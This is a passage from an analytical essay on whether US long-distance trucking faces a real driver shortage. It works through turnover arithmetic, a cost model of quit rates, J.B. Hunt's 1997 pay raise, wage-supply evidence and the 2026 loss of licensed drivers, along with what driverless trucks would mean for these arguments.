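Suppose a group of carriers has 1,000 driving jobs and takes four weeks to fill each vacancy. About 69 jobs would be unfilled at any time with annual turnover of 90 percent, compared with about 12 with turnover of 15 percent.

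The supply of drivers can be the same in both cases. If there are exactly 1,000 drivers for 1,000 seats, then at 90 percent turnover 69 drivers are between jobs while 69 trucks stand idle. Cutting turnover to 15 percent would put nearly 60 more trucks on the road without training any new drivers. On the same assumptions, at 90 percent turnover, general long-distance truckload, with its 313,000 drivers, would have about 22,000 empty seats on an ordinary day.

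Recruiters would still feel short of people. At 90 percent turnover they have to hire 900 drivers a year, or about 17 a week, compared with three a week at 15 percent. If they stopped advertising for a month, another 69 trucks would lose their drivers.

The time it takes to fill an empty seat is a better sign of scarcity than turnover. If qualified drivers became hard to find and each search took eight weeks instead of four, carriers with 90 percent turnover would have about 138 empty seats per 1,000, compared with 23 at carriers with 15 percent turnover. A real shortage therefore hurts high-turnover carriers most, which may be why complaints are loudest in truckload.

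Using driverless trucks to fill these vacancies would also take work from drivers who are between jobs. If the trucks took over the work of 69 seats, the carriers would need 931 human drivers, but 1,000 people would still be competing for those jobs. If turnover stayed at 90 percent and refilling a seat still took four weeks, about 64 of the remaining seats would be empty on an average day, so the carriers could go on reporting vacancies.

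### Why a carrier might accept high turnover

Burks and colleagues built a small mathematical model to show how a carrier that loses nine-tenths of its workforce every year could be minimizing its costs, even though replacing drivers costs money.

The carrier in the model has a fixed number of loads to move. It decides how hard to run each truck, which the researchers call dispatch intensity and measure in loads per truck per month, and how much to pay drivers per load. Running trucks harder means buying fewer of them, but it also keeps drivers away from home longer.

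Drivers want income and time at home. Each extra load brings the same pay but takes away more home time than the one before, so at any rate of pay a driver has a preferred number of loads. The model's "misery index" is the square of the gap between that number and the number the driver is given, so too little work makes drivers miserable as well as too much. The quit rate is the misery index multiplied by *β*, which measures how readily unhappy drivers leave. The carrier pays to train a replacement for each driver who quits.

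This example uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. A truck costs $5,700 a month, and replacing a driver costs $4,000. A driver paid $540 a load prefers to haul nine loads a month, because the ninth takes up home time the driver values at $510 and the tenth would take up home time valued at $570. When drivers have to haul one load more than they want, 7.5 percent of them quit each month, or 90 percent a year.

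| Carrier's choice | Truck cost per load | Pay per load | Replacement cost per load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten loads a month at modest pay | $570 | $540 | $30 | $1,140 |
| Ten loads, with enough pay that drivers want ten | $570 | $600 | $0 | $1,170 |
| Nine loads and more time at home | $633 | $540 | $0 | $1,173 |

The carrier saves about $30 a load, after replacement costs, by paying drivers less and letting more of them quit. Drivers who earn $600 a load are content. Cutting their pay to $570 saves $30 a load and makes them only slightly unhappy, so the extra quitting adds just $7.50 in replacement costs. Cutting it to $540 saves another $30 and adds $22.50. A further cut to $510 would add $37.50, more than it saves, so the carrier stops at $540. Small cuts always save the carrier money because drivers' unhappiness grows with the square of the gap between their pay and $600.

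The general solution is short. Let *R* be the monthly cost of a truck, *C* the cost of replacing a driver, and *λ* the number of drivers per truck, which is normally 1. Money is measured in units that make the monthly cost of lost home time equal to the square of the number of loads; one unit is $30 in the example. The cheapest monthly quit rate is then

*q* = *R* / (*λC*(2*βC* − 1))

With *R* at 190 units, *C* at 133.3 and *β* at 0.075, the formula gives 7.5 percent. It agrees with the solutions for pay and dispatch intensity in the paper's appendix after one correction to the cost equation. As printed, that equation includes wages for every load, but the formula holds only if the carrier pays wages only for loads that have a driver. The two versions give the same result when every truck has a driver.

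With one driver per truck, the quit rate would be zero only if trucks were free or replacing a driver were infinitely expensive. Otherwise, the cheapest way for a carrier to operate always involves some quitting. More expensive trucks raise the quit rate because the carrier runs each one harder, while higher replacement costs lower it.

The last point gives some support to the OOIDA Foundation's complaint that large carriers do not bear the full cost of turnover. Many carriers train beginners under contracts that require the new drivers to work for about a year at entry-level pay or repay the cost. Public funding for driver training, including $57 million in federal grants in 2022, also helps. In the model, turnover becomes more attractive to a carrier when replacing a driver costs it less. Burks and colleagues predict that cheap truck simulators would have the same effect by reducing the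 cost of training.

The model explains why turnover exists better than it explains why the rate is 90 percent. The researchers did not estimate the model's numbers from carriers' accounts, and the result is very sensitive to those numbers. In the example, halving the replacement cost from $4,000 to $2,000 would more than quadruple the cheapest quit rate, and so large an effect is hard to believe. The direction of the model's predictions therefore deserves more weight than their size.

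Competition might force a carrier to choose the cheapest mix even if its managers would rather not. Someone who already has a truck can start a carrier for $5,000 to $10,000, and truckload carriers usually aim for a profit before interest and tax of only 8 to 12 percent of revenue. In the example, spending $30 more per load would take roughly a quarter of that profit.

### Driver assistance and partly automated trucks

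Costello argued in 2019 that automatic braking, steering assistance and similar aids could ease the driver shortage by making the job less stressful. Burks and colleagues treated this as a fall in *β*, meaning that drivers would be less likely to quit over a given amount of overwork. The carrier in their model responds by running trucks harder and paying less per load, and turnover rises. The researchers expect the same result from letting teenagers drive across state lines, if teenagers mind long trips less.

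This prediction depends on how the aids affect drivers. If they make each load less tiring, and drivers will therefore haul more at the same pay, the more natural way to model them is to reduce the burden of a load on the driver and leave *β* alone. The same equations then predict *lower* turnover. In the example, a 10 percent fall in that burden would reduce the cheapest quit rate from 90 percent a year to about 81 percent. "Less stressful" fits this reading at least as well as a change in *β*, so we cannot tell from the model whether driver assistance would raise turnover.

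The researchers also considered a truck that drives itself on certain stretches of highway while its driver sleeps in the cab. The driver would still do the rest of the driving and the other duties. They modeled this as a fall in *λ*, the number of drivers per truck. For a fixed amount of freight, the carrier would need fewer trucks and drivers. It would run the trucks harder and pay drivers more per load, but the extra pay wouldn't make up for the additional time away from home, so turnover would rise. According to their formulas, halving *λ* doubles the quit rate and cuts the number of drivers by about 65 percent.

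None of this applies to driverless trucks. The model's result depends entirely on the link between running a truck harder and keeping its driver away from home longer. A driverless truck can run all night without keeping anyone away from home. The pay, schedules and quit rate of the carrier's remaining drivers would depend on the costs of running the trucks they drive.

The model's formula for the quit rate does not include the amount of freight. If driverless trucks took 40 percent of a carrier's loads and nothing else changed, the carrier would therefore need 40 percent fewer drivers, and those who remained would quit as often as before. Turnover might well fall if human drivers kept only the short trips that get them home, but that would be because their job had changed. Burks and colleagues did not analyze this case. In 2023 they still agreed with Costello that carriers should not count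 on driverless highway trips for many decades, but driverless trucks have since begun hauling freight in Texas.

### J.B. Hunt's pay raise

To reduce high turnover, the large carrier J.B. Hunt announced in the fall of 1996 that it would raise starting pay by 35 percent, close its school for beginners and hire only experienced drivers. The raise took effect in February 1997. The company expected savings from fewer crashes and departures to cover the cost.

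Belzer and colleagues compared the 13 months before J.B. Hunt announced the raise with the 13 months after it took effect. Crashes fell from 1,535 to 783, even though the later period covered more months of driving in total. Turnover fell by about half in their analysis. The company said it fell from 100 to 40 percent, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *J.B. Hunt Pay Package Reduces Driver Turnover* (2000). If refilling a seat took four weeks, the company's figures would mean that empty seats fell from 77 per thousand to 31.

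Besides raising pay, J.B. Hunt added safety bonuses and promised to get drivers home within two weeks of a request. Heavy Duty Trucking (2000) reported that 81 percent of the company's new drivers were inexperienced before the raise, but only 5 percent were by March 1997. The average driver was nearly four years older in the second period. Miles per driver hardly changed, so the company does not seem to have reduced turnover by giving drivers less work.

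Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, tried to separate these influences by accounting for drivers' experience and other characteristics. They found that higher pay made drivers less likely to leave, and that drivers who worked under both pay scales had fewer crashes after the raise. Drivers who stay for a raise may differ from those who leave, but the study makes it unlikely that new hiring rules caused all of the improvement.

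Other carriers could not all have copied J.B. Hunt's plan at once. The company recruited drivers whom others had trained, and if every carrier refused beginners, the supply of experienced drivers would soon shrink. An industry-wide raise would probably reduce turnover by less than J.B. Hunt's did, although carriers could more easily pass on to customers a cost they all shared.

In March 2002 J.B. Hunt cut starting pay back to near its old level. Burks and colleagues infer that high pay with low turnover was not cheaper than the usual strategy, and so was less profitable. The inference fits their model and the fact that most truckload carriers have put up with high turnover since the mid-1980s. If higher pay were clearly cheaper, some of J.B. Hunt's thousands of rivals should have discovered it.

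But the company was also shifting toward intermodal freight, in which a container or trailer makes the long trip by rail and truck drivers handle only the two ends. Ordinary truckload work brought in 38.6 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2000 and employed 6,879 drivers. By fiscal 2012 it brought in 9.6 percent and employed 1,282, while intermodal's share of revenue had grown from 31.5 to 60.8 percent. A company leaving long-distance truckload has less reason to pay extra for a loyal truckload workforce, even if the policy has been paying for itself. The cut also came soon after the 2001 recession, when experienced drivers may have been easier to hire.

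There is direct evidence that the raise at least nearly paid for itself. The drop in crashes recouped at least 80 percent of its cost, according to *Driver pay linked to safety*, Nix's trade-press account of the 2002 study. That figure excludes savings on recruiting and training. In *Returns to compensation in trucking* (2019), Belzer and Michael Faulkiner compared drivers hired under two pay scales at a large truckload carrier, apparently J.B. Hunt. They found that lower hiring, training and crash costs, together with higher productivity, more than offset the higher wages of experienced drivers.

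The cost model of Burks and colleagues does not include a separate cost for crashes. If new drivers crash more often, each departure costs the carrier more than training a replacement, and the cheapest quit rate is lower than in the model. In the invented example, the higher wage costs $60 a load and saves $30 in replacement costs. If fewer crashes saved another $48 (80 percent of the raise), high pay would become the cheaper strategy.

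J.B. Hunt's reversal is therefore weak evidence that higher pay loses money. The raise is stronger evidence against premise 2 of the industry's argument, that better pay and conditions would not fill the jobs in a reasonable time. J.B. Hunt had been hiring mostly beginners, but after the raise it filled its trucks with experienced drivers within months and kept them longer. The company may soon raise pay again to some extent. One of its senior executives said of driver pay in June 2026, "We're going to have to invest", according to FleetOwner's *Driver pay is rising on fleet executives' watch lists* (2026).

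### ATA's reply

ATA says that turnover and a driver shortage are different problems and that long-distance truckload has both. The distinction is sound, and Burks and colleagues accept it. Turnover could be high even with plenty of drivers available, and rapid freight growth could cause a shortage even if no drivers quit.

Costello has at times linked turnover more closely to the shortage. In 2015 he considered turnover at truckload fleets a barometer of the shortage, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Turnover Still Over 90% at Truckload Fleets* (2015). This made some sense, since drivers change jobs more readily when other carriers are hiring. When turnover at large fleets reached 95 percent in 2017, he attributed the rise to a stronger economy, more freight and "fierce competition" for drivers, as quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Driver Turnover up at Large Truckload Fleets* (2017).

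Turnover can also rise when carriers want fewer drivers. In the third quarter of 2019, it rose at both large and small truckload carriers, while Heavy Duty Trucking reported that it fell to 9 percent at less-than-truckload carriers. Costello said the large truckload carriers were reducing their workforces because freight was weak, while the small ones were adding drivers. Because turnover can rise in either case, it is not much use as a sign of a shortage without other measures, such as how long carriers take to replace a driver who leaves.

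Burks and his colleagues infer that high turnover causes managers to perceive a shortage, but they did not test this, for example by comparing complaints from high- and low-turnover carriers in the same market. Their explanation is plausible because the complaints come mainly from the segment with unusually high turnover, and because both the complaints and the high turnover began in the 1980s, soon after deregulation. The explanation does not rule out periods when drivers really are scarce.

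*Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey* (Guthrie, 2026) reports a survey in which carriers were more worried about finding and keeping drivers than about the economy. The government has been taking licensed drivers off the road, so some of the empty trucks probably reflect a smaller supply of drivers. But a truck is left empty whether its driver lost a license or left for a better offer at another carrier, and only the lost license reduces the number of drivers in the industry.

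## Whether pay and hiring respond to scarcity

When drivers lose their licenses, carriers as a group can replace them only with people who don't drive trucks now. Premise 2 of the industry's argument is that better pay and conditions would not bring in enough of those people in a reasonable time. This could be true either because carriers don't raise pay when drivers are scarce or because few people respond when they do. Government surveys can test both explanations for truck driving as a whole. For long-distance trucking, the best evidence comes from the recovery after the 2008–09 recession, the pandemic boom and the loss of licensed drivers since 2025.

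### Driving compared with other blue-collar work

In *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (2018), Burks and Monaco compared truck drivers with other blue-collar workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a shorter version in 2019, and ATA replied to that version. They used two government surveys. In one, employers report how many people they have in each occupation and what they pay them. In the other, members of the same households answer questions twice, twelve months apart, which shows who became a driver or stopped being one during the year. From the household survey, Burks and Monaco used data from 2003 to 2017 on men aged 20 to 65, about 22,000 of whom drove trucks. They left out women, who made up less than 5 percent of drivers.

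Between 2003 and 2016, the number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.5 million to 1.7 million, while other blue-collar employment fell from 28.3 million to 26.9 million. Heavy-truck drivers earned more than other blue-collar workers throughout, but their lead shrank from 10 percent to 6 percent. Their average pay rose from $34,330 to $43,590, slightly less than inflation.

Unemployment averaged 5.5 percent among drivers and 8.1 percent among blue-collar men. Burks and Monaco took this, along with steady job growth, as a sign of a tight market. But in a long shortage, employers should have raised drivers' pay relative to other workers' pay, and drivers' pay advantage was smaller at the end of the period than at the start.

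The economists also compared drivers at for-hire carriers, which complain most about a shortage, with drivers in private fleets. Unemployment was 5.3 percent among for-hire drivers and 5.7 percent among private-fleet drivers, a difference well within the survey's margin of error. If drivers had been much scarcer in for-hire trucking, their unemployment rate should have been clearly lower.

### Who becomes a driver and who stops

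About 22 percent of the drivers in the household survey were in a different occupation a year later. This is well above the 12 percent a year implied by the Bureau's projections, partly because the survey includes some drivers of lighter trucks, who seem to change occupations more often. Interviewers may also classify the same job differently from year to year. Even so, men in most other occupations were more likely than drivers to leave theirs.

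Pay affected who became truck drivers. Among men who changed occupations, those who could expect to earn at least 15 percent more as drivers had 29 percent higher odds of going into for-hire driving, and 32 percent higher odds of going into private-fleet driving, than men who could expect roughly the same pay as before.

The evidence that pay keeps people in for-hire driving is weaker. Drivers whose weekly earnings were one standard deviation higher had 16 percent lower odds of leaving. Burks and Monaco mark this result as significant at the 1 percent level, but the test statistic printed beneath it is 1.67, which is significant only at the 10 percent level. In private fleets, the same difference in earnings was associated with 25 percent lower odds of leaving, and the evidence is stronger.

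Odds like these show that people respond to pay in the expected direction, but not how many drivers a given raise would attract. Economists measure that with the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in the number of workers when pay rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 2, a 5 percent raise would bring in about 10 percent more workers.

Phares and Balthrop (2022), in *Investigating the role of competing wage opportunities in truck driver occupational choice*, estimated how strongly pay influences the choice of an occupation. Using a data set they assembled from public sources, they tested the idea that people compare what they could earn in the occupations open to them. They found that pay influenced the choice of trucking more strongly than the choice of competing occupations such as construction and retail. They attributed the persistent "driver shortage" to trucking wages that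 had not kept pace with wages in those industries.

This directly contradicts premise 2, though the data are not ideal. Burks and colleagues point out that the household survey groups heavy-truck drivers with van drivers and delivery salespeople, and that only about 56 percent of the group drives heavy trucks. Lighter vehicles generally don't require a commercial license, so people can take those jobs more quickly when pay rises, and so the response among tractor-trailer drivers alone may be smaller.

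### Whether truckload is different

In *ATA Statement on Flaws in Bureau of Labor Statistics' Driver Shortage Article* (2019), the American Trucking Associations (ATA) objected mainly that the 2019 article's data could not isolate long-distance truckload, where ATA said the shortage exists. It also objected that some of the data were nearly two decades old and that the economists had ignored the time drivers spend away from home.

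The old data, from a 2002 survey of vehicles, matter little because Burks and Monaco used them mainly to work out which industries run heavy trucks. The objection about the truckload segment is more serious. If truckload employs a sixth of all heavy-truck drivers and raises their pay by 20 percent, average pay in the occupation goes up by only about 3 percent, which is easy to miss. The comparison of unemployment rates doesn't answer this objection either, because the for-hire group included less-than-truckload and parcel drivers.

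But truckload carriers can recruit from the rest of the occupation, since the same license covers all tractor-trailer work. In Burks and Monaco's data, about 5 percent of the people who remained drivers moved from private fleets to for-hire carriers over a year, and about 5 percent moved the other way. With today's 2.07 million drivers, that would be some 80,000 people in each direction, about equal to ATA's highest estimate of the shortage. Misclassified jobs probably inflate the figure. Still, truckload carriers do not depend only on newcomers, and they could gain experienced drivers by making a more attractive offer.

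ATA is right that nights away from home make trucking different from most blue-collar jobs. A job that keeps people on the road for weeks has to pay more than a similar one that doesn't, so a 6 percent lead in pay may be too small. That gives reason to expect carriers to pay more, but it doesn't show that higher pay would fail.

Home building is a useful comparison because construction as a whole supplied about 11 percent of new drivers, more than any other industry outside transportation and warehousing. Pay in long-distance trucking fell below pay in home building around 2000. The gap almost closed in 2011 and 2012, then widened again. In KRPS's *Is long haul trucking really facing a driver shortage* (2024), Burks said that the average wage in long-distance trucking had been lower than in home building from 2006 to 2024, which he considered inconsistent with a persistent shortage. The pay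 figures include office staff and mechanics, so they are only a rough guide to what drivers earn.

A carrier that pays less than local builders may well have trucks without drivers, so the comparison does not refute premise 1. But premise 2 holds only if jobs stay unfilled even when the pay is good, and long-distance carriers have rarely tried paying more than the builders do.

### The recovery from 2009 to 2016

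After the recession, carriers did raise pay. Burks and colleagues found that average hourly pay for nonmanagerial workers in long-distance general freight rose 11 percent after inflation, from $23.17 in September 2009 to $25.75 in February 2016 (in 2022 dollars). The number of these workers grew 15.7 percent, from a low of 582,500 in April 2010 to 674,000 in February 2016.

In those years, the workforce grew by about 1.4 percent for each 1 percent increase in pay. If premise 2 had been true, higher pay should have led to little hiring.

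That ratio allows a rough estimate of the raise it would take to fill a shortage of 60,000 drivers, the low end of the range that Aurora attributes to ATA for 2025:

- Long-distance truckload has about 313,000 drivers, so 60,000 more would be an increase of 19 percent. Dividing by 1.4 gives a pay rise of between 13 and 14 percent.
- The whole occupation has 2.07 million drivers, so 60,000 more would be an increase of 2.9 percent. Dividing by 1.4 gives a pay rise of about 2 percent.

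If a driver earned 60 cents a mile, the larger raise would add about 8 cents a mile and the smaller one a little over a cent.

The ratio is not a true elasticity, because other things besides pay changed between 2009 and 2016. Early in the recovery, many people were out of work and carriers could hire them without raising pay, which makes the ratio too high. Later, builders and factories were hiring again, so carriers had to pay more just to keep the drivers they had, which makes it too low. The figures for pay and jobs also start seven months apart, and both include less-than-truckload carriers and people who don't drive.

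Applying one ratio to both groups is also a problem because truckload carriers can hire drivers away from other kinds of trucking, while the occupation as a whole has to attract people from outside. The number of truckload drivers should therefore respond more strongly to truckload pay than the number of drivers in the whole occupation does to the occupation's pay. So the 13 to 14 percent is more likely to be too high, and the 2 percent too low. The next table shows how much the answer depends on the ratio.

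| Extra workers for each 1% of pay | Raise needed in truckload alone | Raise needed across the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| 1.4% | 13.7% | 2.1% |
| 2.8% | 6.8% | 1.0% |

Even the highest of these figures is below the 35 percent by which J.B. Hunt raised its starting pay in 1997. A 27 percent raise would hurt carriers and their customers, but the obstacle to hiring would still be cost. The claim that automation only fills empty jobs depends on there being nobody to hire.

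### The pandemic boom

Demand for trucks rose much faster in 2020 and 2021, when households bought goods instead of services. Job openings in transportation, warehousing and utilities rose from 274,000 in April 2020 to 705,000 in December 2021. Between May 2020 and May 2022, long-distance truckload carriers' prices rose 60 percent, according to a federal index that Burks and colleagues cite.

Employment in long-distance truckload grew by 11.4 percent, from 498,300 in July 2020 to 555,100 in August 2022. These figures leave out the self-employed, many of whom also started hauling freight. The number of business locations in the segment, a rough indicator of how many small firms entered, rose by more than a third between early 2020 and the end of 2022.

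After the boom ended, prices fell to 24 percent below their peak by August 2023, and carriers had more trucks than they could use. Job openings in the broader sector were down 37 percent by June of that year. Weaker demand, as well as the extra drivers, helped end the scarcity. The segment had added more than 50,000 employees in about two years, which is a long wait for a shipper with goods to move but much shorter than the eight or nine years that ATA's forecasts covered.

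Richards and Rutledge (2023), in *COVID-19, Truck Rates and Trucking Shortages*, took the shortage more seriously. They modeled how drivers and firms search for each other and then bargain over pay. They estimated that the pandemic raised for-hire drivers' wages by about 38 percent and average truck rates by nearly 50 percent. They attributed a significant part of the rise in rates to a mismatch between openings and successful hires. They suggested that more public trucking schools would be part of the answer if market incentives could not attract enough drivers.

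If pay rose 38 percent while employment grew 11.4 percent, that would imply only 0.3 percent more workers for each 1 percent increase in pay, a much weaker response than in the earlier recovery. At that ratio, truckload carriers would have to raise pay by over 60 percent to attract 60,000 drivers. But the 38 percent is a model estimate, not an observed raise. In the government's survey of employers, drivers' average hourly pay in the trucking industry was about the same in 2022 as in 2005 after inflation. The survey pools three years of answers, so a sudden jump would show up slowly, but an increase anywhere near 38 percent should have been visible.

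Richards and Rutledge also misread the industry's turnover. They wrote that 94 percent turnover means nearly everyone who enters trucking in a given year has stopped driving a year later, but most of those drivers have only changed companies. They define a shortage by comparing the rates at which jobs form and end, which is not the same as a lack of willing workers at the going wage. Their study is good evidence that drivers were hard to find in 2021 and that this made freight more expensive, but it doesn't show that the market failed to respond. They describe the market as moving quickly toward a new balance at a higher wage.

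### The loss of drivers since 2025

In both earlier periods, customers wanted more freight moved. In 2026 demand has grown little, yet prices have risen steeply. *Holiday Freight Meets a Tight Trucking Market* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the average spot rate for a dry van, the ordinary enclosed trailer, reached $3.05 a mile in October, the highest monthly figure since February 2022. The table gives Lockridge's figures for the three main kinds of trailer and percentages calculated from them.

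| Trailer | Spot rate per mile, October 2026 | Rise in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dry van | $3.05 | $0.98 (47%) |
| Refrigerated | $3.60 | $1.12 (45%) |
| Flatbed | $3.61 | $1.10 (44%) |

Carriers were also turning down 12.9 percent of the loads contract customers offered. They do this when they have no truck available or can earn more elsewhere. FreightWaves' *Freight Market Alert* (2026) had reported in September that such refusals were rising across the country.

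When prices rise while volumes stay flat, the likely cause is a fall in supply. Abbott (2026), in *Freight rates rise as trucking capacity shrinks, despite sluggish demand*, noted that volumes in August were slightly better or slightly worse than in July, depending on the report. How much of the fall in supply comes from a loss of drivers is in dispute.

Estimates of that loss vary widely. Enforcement has removed about 28,000 drivers so far, or 1.4 percent of the occupation, while J.B. Hunt forecasts a loss of 214,000 to 437,000. Timing explains part of the gap. A federal appeals court suspended an earlier version of the rule on foreign nationals' licenses in November 2025, and the final version took effect only in March 2026. Many of the people it disqualifies can keep driving until their licenses are due for renewal.

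The forecast also counts licenses, some of which belong to people who don't drive tractor-trailers. Burks and Monaco cite a federal estimate that about 4 million people used commercial licenses at work in 2017, when employers had 1.75 million heavy-truck drivers. Many of the others drove buses or smaller trucks. The number of truck drivers lost may therefore be well below the number of licenses canceled.

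Losing 28,000 drivers, or 1.4 percent of the total, could have pushed spot rates up by nearly half. If most of those drivers worked in long-distance truckload, that segment lost up to 9 percent of its drivers. Spot rates also exaggerate changes in scarcity because they apply to the loads that customers most urgently need to move. Some drivers may also have quit before anyone checked their English or their papers, and the count would not include them.

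The licensing rules are probably not the whole explanation. Fisher (2026), in *Is there a trucking capacity illusion?*, blamed carrier closures and trade friction as well as regulation. Freight had been weak since 2022, and many carriers had closed. When a carrier closes, its drivers can look for work elsewhere, so closures alone should have made drivers easier to hire. Yet ACT Research's index of driver availability fell sharply between December and March. Closures more likely explain why the market had so little spare capacity when the drivers left. Closures are also easy to reverse, since a truck owner can set up a carrier in two or three months.

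Another explanation is freight for data centers. Builders need steel, generators and cooling equipment, much of which travels on flatbeds. If this were the main cause, flatbed rates should have risen the most, but they rose by a slightly smaller percentage than other trucking rates. Data centers may still have contributed, since some trucks can switch between trailers, which would spread the effect, but they can hardly account for a 45 percent increase in the price of refrigerated freight.

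The evidence therefore points to a real shortage of drivers at the going wage in 2026, which had not cleared by early December. *Truckstop, FTR* (Guthrie, 2026) reported at the end of November that refrigerated spot rates were at their highest since early 2022. *Thanksgiving spot market sees higher van and flatbed rates, lower reefer rates* (Hume, 2026) reported that refrigerated rates slipped during Thanksgiving week, while van and flatbed rates rose even though volumes dropped sharply. The holidays always disturb the market, so a few weeks of prices prove little. There was a slight sign of easing in October, when van rates rose by 4 cents, half their average monthly increase over the past year, and flatbed rates did not rise.

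Pay has begun to respond. Fong described driver pay as rising in September, and J.B. Hunt said in June that it would have to spend more on drivers. Whether the raises are large enough depends on how many drivers leave. At the ratio from the earlier recovery, replacing 28,000 drivers would take a raise of about 1 percent across the occupation, or 7 percent in truckload if that sector lost all of them and had to replace them alone. Replacing 214,000 to 437,000 would take between 8 and 19 percent across the occupation, assuming that every lost license belonged to a heavy-truck driver and that customers shipped as much as before. Higher rates would lead some customers to ship less or use rail, so carriers would not need to replace every lost driver.

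Raises of that size would be the hardest test of premise 2 so far, because the disqualified drivers cannot come back at any wage. Most replacements would have to be new to the job or return from other work. Carriers also have reason to hesitate, because if a court strikes down the final rule or the government relaxes it, thousands of drivers could return and carriers would be paying more than they needed to.

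### Whether carriers can pass on higher pay

The best argument for premise 2 is that carriers cannot afford the raises that would attract more drivers. Much of it comes from Burks and colleagues, who reject the idea of a long shortage. A firm with one truck can move a load about as cheaply as a firm with a thousand, and customers seldom pay extra for a well-known name, so carriers compete mainly on price. Because labor makes up about 40 percent of their running costs, keeping pay down is one of their main ways to compete.

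A raise of 13.7 percent, the middle figure for truckload in the earlier table, would add about 5.5 percent to a carrier's costs. If a carrier raised pay when its competitors did not, and could not raise its prices, it would lose roughly half of the 8 to 12 percent profit that truckload carriers usually aim for. Its managers would be right that they could not afford the raise, unless they saved as much on crashes and recruiting as J.B. Hunt may have.

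But if all carriers had to pay more, none would lose business to a cheaper rival, and raising freight rates by about 5 percent would cover the cost. Customers have accepted far larger increases. They paid 60 percent more in 2022 than in 2020, and spot rates have risen about 45 percent in the past year. At October's rates, a 5 percent increase would be 15 cents a mile for a dry van, less than a sixth of the past year's rise.

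Richards and Rutledge provide some evidence to the contrary. In their data on refrigerated trucking, a 10 percent increase in wages was associated with only a 1.7 percent increase in rates. If labor is 40 percent of costs, carriers would need to raise rates by about 4 percent to recover the full wage increase, so they seem to have passed on less than half of it. But Richards and Rutledge compared average wages for all trucking workers in a state with the price of hauling produce on particular routes. Such a loose match tends to make the link between wages and rates look weaker than it is.

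Timing is a bigger obstacle to raising pay than the size of the raise. As Burks and Monaco point out, much truckload freight moves under contracts whose rates rise slowly. At the start of an upturn, a carrier may have to outbid others for drivers while its customers are still paying last year's rates. It also knows that prices fell by almost a quarter after the 2022 peak, and that cutting drivers' pay in the next slump would be painful. These are good reasons for pay to rise late and by less than freight rates, but they can only explain a shortage that lasts for months or perhaps a couple of years, not one that has lasted since the 1980s.

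Driverless trucks could make it harder for carriers to pass the cost of higher pay on to customers. Today a scarcity of drivers raises costs for every truckload carrier, so rates go up and carriers can afford to offer drivers more. If some carriers could add trucks without hiring anyone, they could take the extra freight at lower rates, and the others would have less money for raises. Premise 2, which is supposed to justify driverless trucks, might then become true because of them.

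## Bad jobs and wasted working time

Better working conditions and higher pay might fill empty trucks, but a truck can also stand empty because there is nothing to haul. Carriers left about 10 percent of their trucks without drivers in 2025, according to *Trucking Fleets Faced Record Operating Costs During Third Year of Freight Recession* (Lockridge, 2026). The figure comes from the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), a research group associated with ATA. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) explains that carriers had parked many trucks for lack of freight.

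When there is freight to haul, the best clue is what licensed drivers are doing instead. If most have retired or can't pass a drug test, carriers are short of people. If they are driving for a supermarket chain, the people exist and the truckload job is losing them to a better one. Four measures help compare the jobs:

- pay per hour worked, counting unpaid hours spent waiting, loading or inspecting the truck
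- nights away from home
- predictability, meaning how much weekly pay and the day of getting home vary
- injury and health, including crashes and lost sleep

### The National Academies study

In the 2021 infrastructure law, Congress requested a study of how pay and working conditions affect long-distance drivers. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government, published it in October 2024. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) sponsored the study (Blatt, 2024, *Report Offers Strategies for Understanding the Impacts of Compensation and Working Conditions*).

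The National Academies' *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024) reviews more than two dozen studies of why drivers leave. Drivers whose weekly earnings varied more were more likely to quit. Drivers who served one customer for a long period quit less than drivers who went wherever the next load was, even at the same pay. The study committee warned that such findings do not prove cause, and people who want a settled life may well seek out the regular routes. Still, the findings fit the low turnover at private fleets and less-than-truckload carriers.

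The committee concluded that high turnover is a structural feature of long-distance truckload trucking, where carriers compete on price. It called claims of a long-term driver shortage "spurious" and said managers believe there is one because of the high turnover.

The committee relied heavily on Burks and his co-authors and on Phares and Balthrop for this conclusion, so it is more a wider panel's endorsement of their work than independent evidence. The conclusion also predates most of the recent loss of licensed drivers, so it is not evidence of whether drivers are scarce in 2026.

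The committee also hired Viscelli, the sociologist who wrote *Driverless?*, to interview drivers at truck stops in the fall of 2023. In the National Academies' *Long-Distance Truck Driver Interviews* (2024), he summarized the answers of 45 drivers at for-hire carriers, who spent between two days and a month on the road at a time. Almost two-thirds planned to stay in long-haul trucking, but only about half planned to stay with their carrier. Most of those who wanted to leave their carrier mentioned better wages or local delivery work. One had twice been awake for 23 or 24 hours after long waits at warehouses. He knew of a waste-management company eight minutes from his home where he could make $24 or $25 an hour and have weekends off.

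Viscelli did not seek a representative sample, and his truck-stop interviews left out people who had already quit long-haul driving. The interviews are useful mainly for details about pay and hours that government surveys don't cover.

The National Academies' *Key Conclusions, Recommendations, and Ideas for Future Research* (2024) found existing research insufficient to show whether pay methods and working conditions affect how safely people drive. It explains that carriers' pay records are proprietary and that nearly all truckload carriers pay by the mile or the load, which leaves little to compare. This is a reason for some caution about the crash savings at J.B. Hunt.

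Land Line's *Truck driver pay study falls flat* (2024), an opinion piece from the owner-operators' association, blamed carriers for withholding the data. The carriers may have had something to hide, but full records would not have solved the problem of nearly uniform pay methods.

### ATA's reply

The committee said it could not check ATA's shortage estimates either, because their methods are proprietary. ATA defended the estimates in a statement to the trade magazine CCJ, published in *ATA contests new report questioning existence of driver shortage*. It said the committee had ignored driver quality and regulation, and repeated Costello's point that some carriers have to reject 90 percent of applicants.

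The committee said little about applicants who fail the requirements, but the quality of applicants depends partly on the job. J.B. Hunt hired mostly beginners until it raised pay, after which it found enough experienced drivers. A carrier that rejects nine applicants in ten may be offering a job that few qualified drivers want.

ATA also argued that the "classic economists' definition" of a shortage, which it described as a lack of workers even when wages rise, does not apply to truck drivers. Most economists would say "at the going wage", but ATA's version is close to premise 2. If it doesn't apply to drivers, higher wages could bring in enough of them, and the argument that only machines can fill the driving jobs is much weaker.

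ATA also repeated its 2019 objection that economists ignore time away from home, which is better read as a reason to pay drivers more.

### From cents per mile to dollars per hour

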